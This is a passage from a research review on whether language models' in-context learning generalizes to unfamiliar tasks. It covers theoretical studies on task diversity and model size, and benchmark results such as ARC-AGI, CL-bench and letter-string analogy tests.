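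Another model trained on all three kinds of function at once. On four new kinds, such as cubic functions, it did about as well as the best of the three specialized models. Wang and colleagues explain this with a theory in which pre-training consists of several groups of linear tasks, and the model's answer is a weighted average of the answers from each group. For two groups α and β, the demonstrations change the ratio of their weights as follows:

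$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\, e^{\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w}$$

Here π is a group's share of the pre-training data and π̃ is its weight after the demonstrations. Ψ_μ is positive if the inputs in the prompt look more like those of α, and Ψ_w is positive if the functions of α fit the demonstrations better. The paper calls the second effect a "low-test-error preference", where the error is measured on the demonstrations.

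A small invented example shows what this means for an unfamiliar rule. Suppose that a model has met only three functions, equally often: y = x, y = 3x and y = −x. The prompt now follows y = x², with the demonstrations (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. If the model expects normal noise with a variance of 2 in the labels, each function's weight is proportional to e to the power of minus its total squared error divided by 4:

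| Function | Squared errors on the demonstrations | Total | Weight | Answer for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 0 + 4 | 4 | 73% | 3 |
| y = 3x | 4 + 4 | 8 | 27% | 9 |
| y = −x | 4 + 36 | 40 | about 0% | −3 |

The model answers 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 9 ≈ 4.6, but the right answer is 9, as given by y = 3x. That function has the lower weight because it fits the demonstrations less well. The function that best fits the demonstrations can therefore be wrong for a query that lies elsewhere.

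Adding the demonstration (3, 9) moves nearly all the weight to y = 3x, so for x = 4 the model predicts 12 instead of 16. If it had been trained on every possible slope, it would use the best-fitting one, 36/14 ≈ 2.57, and predict 10.3. More demonstrations change which line the model fits, but they never make it fit a parabola.

The theorem behind the preference is less general than the paper suggests by calling its assumptions mild. One assumption requires the inputs in the prompt to be spread exactly evenly in all directions. Another can't hold as written for inputs with more than one dimension, because it requires the minimum eigenvalue of a matrix to be positive, when that matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero. The experiments are better evidence for the preference. In a simulation where all groups had the same inputs, the groups whose functions fitted the prompt better received more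 weight.

Wang and colleagues trained models on up to a million different linear functions, but adding more linear functions did not improve their performance on quadratic functions or neural networks.

They also question what it means when a model learns labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", as large PaLM and GPT models did. In their synthetic version, the model computes a linear function of the input, finds a demonstration with a similar result and copies its label. Models trained with more label symbols could do this with unseen symbols, but only when the underlying function was still linear. On this account, success with "Foo" and "Bar" requires judging the text in a familiar way and looking up a label, and doesn't show that a model can learn a new rule.

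### How varied the training tasks must be

A million linear functions from one distribution may cover only a small part of the space of possible tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied that coverage. They again used linear functions, each defined by a 10-dimensional vector w of length 1, so that each task is a point on a sphere. They trained models on tasks from 12 caps around one pole, with half-angles from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), and tested each model on narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

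With caps below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low and almost the same everywhere, even at the opposite pole. Label noise moved the transition to about 135°.

In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the surface and one of 105° about 78%. The models that generalized everywhere were therefore trained on nearly the whole task space. However, the transition also stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of the surface.

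With few demonstrations, models trained on a narrow cap beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they have already learned roughly where w lies. Narrow training thus widens the gap both by improving ID performance and by harming performance on unfamiliar tasks.

A predictor that used the training distribution optimally would never guess a w outside the cap. For caps of 45° or more, the transformers did better outside the cap than such a predictor would, so they generalized because they had not fitted the training distribution perfectly. A more capable model might fit it more closely and generalize less. The experiments show no sign of this in deeper models, since those with 2, 3 and 10 layers all had the transition at about 120°. But depth was the only aspect of size that varied. Every model used 128 numbers per position, so even the deepest has only around two million parameters.

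The number of training tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of every size. With too few tasks, the models learned only those tasks and failed on new ones even inside the cap. Models trained on more tasks from a narrow cap generalized only inside it, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap generalized everywhere.

They saw similar transitions in a classification task and with small nonlinear networks as the functions to learn, where the angle was about 60° or 135° depending on how they drew the parameters. When they varied the inputs instead of the tasks, they saw a less regular transition at about 105°. They suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers failed because their training inputs were not diverse enough.

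These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Goddard and colleagues' unfamiliar tasks are still linear functions, so a model that has learned least squares can solve them all. Training on more linear functions wouldn't teach it to fit a quadratic one. Transformers can also fail on unfamiliar linear functions. Hill, Eyre and Creager, whom Goddard and colleagues cite, found that transformers failed on vectors w at right angles to all those seen in training. Even a narrow cap, by contrast, contains vectors with some component in every direction.

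### Why larger models might be easier to distract

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes model size in its theory to explain why larger models react more strongly to flipped labels and irrelevant text in the prompt.

Shi and colleagues' first setting is again linear regression, with inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism a transformer uses to relate parts of its input to each other. Its size is the rank r of its attention matrix, which is the number of input directions it can use. They prove that the best model of rank r uses only the r directions in which the training inputs vary most. They compare these strong directions to words like "positive" and "negative" in language, and the weak ones to words like "even" and "just".

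Let K be the part of the label's variance that comes from directions the model uses, and L the part from directions it ignores. For a prompt with M demonstrations and label noise of variance σ², after pre-training on long prompts, the expected squared error is approximately

$$L + \frac{(r+1)K + rL + r\sigma^2}{M}$$

A larger model uses more of the useful directions, so L shrinks. But each extra direction also adds noise, because in a short prompt even a useless feature will correlate with the labels by chance. This noise shrinks with more demonstrations.

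Three invented cases each have four directions, 16 demonstrations and a total label variance of 10. In the first two, the strongest direction contributes 8 of that variance and the second strongest contributes 2. In the third, the label depends only on the two weakest directions.

| Directions used (r) | Strong directions matter, no label noise | Strong directions matter, noise variance 32 | Weak directions matter, no label noise |
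|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 |

The medium-sized model does best in the first case, and the smallest does best with noisy labels. The claim that larger models are easier to distract rests on these cases. In the third case, only the largest model can do the task. So the theory predicts that, under a shift, scale helps when the new task depends on features that were minor in pre-training and hurts when it depends only on the major ones.

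The label in the second setting follows a nonlinear rule, the product of two hidden features that are each either +1 or −1. Model size is the number of attention heads, units that each pick out a different pattern in the input. When two of the eight features are important, a model with four heads can handle tasks about those two, and one with eight heads can handle any pair. On the tasks both models can handle, the noise reaching the output is half as large in the smaller model, by the paper's measure.

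Part of the disadvantage comes from the simplified model, a single layer of linear attention. Each extra direction adds to its error, even when the labels have no noise. Least squares makes no error on noiseless labels once there are as many demonstrations as dimensions, and Garg and colleagues' transformers came close to this. In their test with noisy labels, larger models did no worse than small ones, but all 20 directions mattered equally, so the test doesn't show whether unimportant features increase large models' error.

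### The theory against real language models

Shi and colleagues tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five classification datasets, with 16 demonstrations and a growing share of flipped labels. Larger models were more accurate when no labels were flipped but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew. The small models' accuracy stayed flat and rarely fell below chance. The pattern was similar or stronger in models without instruction tuning.

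This matches the earlier results with PaLM and GPT-3 but supports the theory only in part. A few flipped labels resemble random noise, but when every label is flipped, the demonstrations consistently follow a new rule, and the theory no longer predicts a difference between model sizes. In the regression setting, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so flipping all of them reverses the answer for a model of any rank. In the second setting, flipping all the labels changes nothing for either model, because the best solution consists of paired units that cancel the change of sign. Small language models seem to keep to the usual meaning of "positive", a prior preference that neither setting includes.

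A second test is closer to the theory. Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured how strongly attention in the last layer linked the labels to each part. Llama-2-13B attended mainly to the review, and Llama-2-70B attended to both parts. The result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from two models and 100 prompts, and attention to a sentence doesn't mean that the sentence changed the answer. Qiu, Peng and colleagues ran tests with irrelevant numbers and found that the 70B model was not consistently easier to distract than the smaller ones.

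In Shi and colleagues' theory, the effect of size also depends on the training data. A larger model is less robust than a smaller one only if its pre-training taught it irrelevant or harmful features and the prompt contains noise. If either condition is missing, both models should be equally robust.

### Task diversity or size?

The finding that models fit familiar functions is hard to check in language models, because nobody can list the functions in a web corpus. Wang and colleagues tried with Llama-3-8B. In one test, the model had to give the opposite of a word with its letters reversed, so the right output for "hot" would be "dloc". The model tended to reverse the query instead, which would give "toh". Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the more common task.

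In another test, Llama had to sort random words into ten classes using a random linear rule on the vector that represents each word inside the model. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, though much higher when it could look up the same word earlier in the prompt. A GPT-2 model trained on this kind of task succeeded, but its vectors had 20 numbers per word instead of 4,096, so the difficulty of the task, as well as its unfamiliarity, may have contributed to Llama's failure. Llama-2-7B also failed, but the two Llama models are too close in size to show whether larger ones would do better.

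When models come from different families, task diversity could plausibly explain differences in generalization that might otherwise be attributed to size. For example, Llama 2 may have generalized better than PaLM on question formation because its training data was larger and probably more varied. Goddard and colleagues varied only the training tasks of small transformers, and their results show that this alone can change how well a model generalizes.

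Task diversity is a weaker explanation for differences within a model family. OPT-13B and OPT-30B, for example, were trained on the same data, so different data can't explain why OPT-30B did better on HANS. A larger model might still learn more of the rare tasks in the same corpus, so size could help by increasing the diversity of tasks the model learns. None of these experiments tests this. Testing it would require training models of several sizes at each level of task diversity, with a much wider range of sizes than the two to ten layers that Goddard and colleagues tried, and checking whether larger models need less varied training before they generalize.

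## Tests of current models on unfamiliar rules

Researchers who want to test a language model on an unfamiliar rule usually have to invent one. Some benchmarks give a model a few examples of such a rule and ask it to apply the rule to another case. Language models failed the best-known of these benchmarks almost completely until 2024. By late 2026, the best models scored over 95% on its harder successor. It's hard to say how much of this improvement comes from size, because developers rarely publish parameter counts and also changed how they train models and how long the models reason before answering.

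### An ARC-AGI task

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first two, each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and one more grid for which the solver must produce the result. A language model can read the grids as text, with a number for each color. This invented puzzle is much easier than most real ones:

```
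Example 1          Example 2          New grid
3 0 0     3 0 0    0 0 4     0 0 4    0 0 0 2
0 5 5  →  0 3 3    5 0 0  →  4 0 0    0 5 0 0  →  ?
0 5 0     0 3 0    5 5 0     4 4 0    5 5 5 0
```

Only the 5s change. They become 3s in Example 1 and 4s in Example 2. In both examples they take the color of the one other colored cell, so the 5s in the new grid should become 2s. Neither example contains a 2 or a grid this wide, so the answer can't be copied from them. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

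*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI as a measure of few-shot generalization on novel tasks. A model that solves an ARC-AGI puzzle from its prompt alone is doing in-context learning on an unfamiliar task. The query isn't necessarily out-of-distribution relative to the demonstrations, because one rule covers both. The benchmark also has no in-distribution score for comparison, so it measures how well models do on unfamiliar tasks but not how much accuracy they lose compared with familiar ones.

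### From 0% to 95%

The scores up to 2024 are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), those for April 2025 from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | OpenAI model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7 | – |
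| April 2025 | o3 (medium reasoning effort) | 53 | 2.9 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

o3-preview was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and more complex rules. The best models went from about 3% to over 90% on it in 15 months. It can no longer separate them well, since the difference between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 is about one puzzle in 120.

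### What else changed

ARC Prize saw o3-preview's score as evidence that scaling alone was not enough. GPT-3 and GPT-4o were four years apart, but their scores differed by only 5 points, and ARC Prize argued that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." It explained that a model like GPT-4 stores many small programs from its training data and retrieves the one that best matches the prompt. Wang and colleagues found something similar in small transformers, which fitted a familiar function to an unfamiliar task. According to ARC Prize, retrieval works for familiar tasks, but a new task requires combining stored programs into a new one. It suspected that o3-preview did this by searching through many possible chains of thought.

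OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o or o3-preview, so outsiders cannot plot their scores against size. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison. Training on these puzzles could teach a model the format and common kinds of transformation, even if the test puzzles use different rules.

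The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different model. OpenAI said it had not trained this one directly on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely. It still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, so direct practice can't fully explain the improvement.

The effect of reasoning is easier to separate from that of size, because one can vary the amount of reasoning without changing the weights:

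| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7 | – |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5 | – |
| o3, low effort | 41 | 1.9 |
| o3, medium effort | 53 | 2.9 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 21 | 1.6 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 42 | 2.3 |

o3-preview made half as many errors when it used about 172 times the compute. On ARC-AGI-1, o4-mini, presumably the smaller model, matched o3 when o4-mini used medium effort and o3 used low effort. At these settings, o4-mini cost $0.23 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 and o3 cost $1.22. At equal effort, o3 was 11 to 20 points ahead on ARC-AGI-1. More reasoning can therefore make up for a smaller model, but the larger model may still do better with the same amount of reasoning.

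Extra reasoning helped either model solve only about one more puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. It seems to help only with puzzles that a model can already nearly solve. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, gains from reasoning time also typically level off.

The software around a model also affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between steps, even though the second run used a lower effort setting. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test ICL in the sense used here, because it provides no demonstrations and the model must explore an environment and work out the goal.

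Another approach is to train on each puzzle at test time. ARC Prize describes networks that do all their task-specific training this way and are extremely small for their ARC-AGI performance. They show that a system doesn't have to be large to infer some of these rules, although this isn't in-context learning.

### Models of known size

Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, has about one trillion parameters. Inkling-Small, released two weeks later, has 276 billion and the same architecture, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) notes that the smaller model also uses less than a third as many parameters for each token. Here are their ARC-AGI scores, with those of a much smaller model from Alibaba:

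| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | about 1,000B | 79.5 | 36.5 |
| Inkling-Small | 276B | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 87.5 | 42.4 |

The smaller the model, the higher it scored, which is the reverse of what one would expect if size decided the result. The differences on ARC-AGI-2 are small for a test of 120 puzzles, where each score is uncertain by four to five points, so the smaller models may not be better. But a trillion parameters evidently gave Inkling no clear advantage. Thinking Machines may have improved its training in the two weeks between releases, so even the two Inkling models may differ in more than size.

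In the next generation, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Mini scored 49.3%. The two models may differ in more than size, because Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the Mini as a looped transformer, a design that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly.

Results for Anthropic's models are more favorable to scale. Within about two weeks in 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 61.3%, 83.9% and 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The models are probably listed here in increasing order of size, but Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, and their training may also have differed.

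*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by splitting each task between two models. The first reads a few demonstrations and writes down a rule without seeing the query. The second, always Qwen3-4B, applies the rule to the query, so only the size of the rule-writer varied. On a set of tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, accuracy rose from 12% with a 1.7B rule-writer to 57% with a 32B one.

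However, Qwen3-4B scored 53% on the same tasks when it answered directly from the demonstrations, and only 38% when it wrote the rule first. Most of the gain from using the 32B model therefore only made up for this drop. Writing a rule first also lowered the scores of the four other models that had not been trained to write rules, including GPT-5. After reinforcement learning on writing rules, a 4B rule-writer reached 62%, so training could replace an eightfold increase in size.

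The paper calls these tasks out-of-distribution, but it appears to mean that they differ from its own training tasks, not from the demonstrations. Without the paper's training, Qwen3-4B scored 53% on them and 29% on the "in-distribution" set. The experiment is good evidence that larger models infer better rules from examples, but it doesn't measure whether their performance drops less under a distribution shift.

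### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

Researchers earlier disagreed about whether GPT-3 could work out new rules or only recognized familiar material. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave it letter-string puzzles such as "a b c d becomes a b c e, so what does i j k l become?" GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most types of problem.

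In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reordered the alphabet and stated the new order in the prompt. For example, if l and m trade places and the task is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, "i j k m" becomes "i j k l", but a model that keeps to the ordinary alphabet answers "i j k n". People still did well with altered alphabets, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Greater capability was not enough to remove the problem, since even GPT-4 had it.

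Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that puzzles with an altered alphabet also require counting positions in a list, which these models did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. The disagreement is partly about whether counting belongs to the ability being tested. If it doesn't, the drop is weak evidence about the models' ability to reason by analogy. But someone who wants a model to apply an unfamiliar rule needs it to count as well as reason by analogy. Neither side varied model size while keeping training constant.

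### Rules in long documents

Models can score well on small grids and still fail to learn other material from a prompt. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long contexts with new information, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the 1,899 tasks. With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

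Failing a single requirement makes the whole answer wrong, as in exact-match scoring of long outputs. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, so a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would solve only about 25% of tasks with that many requirements.

CL-bench also mainly tests whether models can use explicitly stated information, rather than learn from demonstrations. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements to their sources and found that 71.6% came from explicit statements and only 2.0% from implicit examples. The tasks closest to ICL, in which the model must infer a pattern from data or work within a simulated environment, were the hardest, with an average score of 11.8%.

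More reasoning helped less here than on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.1 rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the scores describe models from around the start of 2026. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in developer or training.

### When the demonstrations and queries differ

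Two studies combine material the model shouldn't know with a shift between the demonstrations and the query. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros or whether a path leads out of a maze. A program generated the demonstrations from one distribution and the queries from five, ranging from the same as the demonstrations' to very different. The four models were given up to 100 demonstrations.

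The paper reports the slope of accuracy across the five distances. The slopes match the spread of the scores only if each is the change per step, so the total loss is about four times the slope:

| Model | Average accuracy with chain of thought | Loss with chain of thought | Average loss over prompt types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 45 | 5 | 3 |
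| Mixtral 8x7B | 38 | 4 | 1 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model with chain of thought but also lost the most accuracy, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than Phi-3.5. More accurate models therefore didn't reliably have smaller gaps. This is only indirect evidence about scale because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models. The differences between models also narrowed as the number of demonstrations grew.

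Chain-of-thought prompts were the most sensitive to the shift, and they had also widened the gap on question formation in Mueller and colleagues' tests. But de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and the sensitivity was hard to see once those formatting errors were separated out, so part of the loss may come from formatting. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but expects them to do better while still struggling with shifts.

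One such model appears in Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking a solved programming problem as a demonstration and varied how closely the query resembled it. Each row has 64 problems:

| Query | Without a demonstration | With a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 26 | 65 |
| The same problem, in another programming language | 24 | 57 |
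| A new story with the same solution | 29 | 63 |
| A different problem of the same type | 24 | 17 |
| An unrelated problem | 22 | 10 |

The demonstration helped a lot as long as it contained the solution, even in a different story. When the model had to find a new solution, it did worse than with no demonstration, even on problems of the same type. A random demonstration also lowered accuracy on the original problems, from 26% to 21%, so some of the harm probably comes from unhelpful material in the prompt. A larger model might be better at ignoring such material, as most of the largest ones were when Qiu, Peng and colleagues edited the reviews in their prompts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested only the 4B model.
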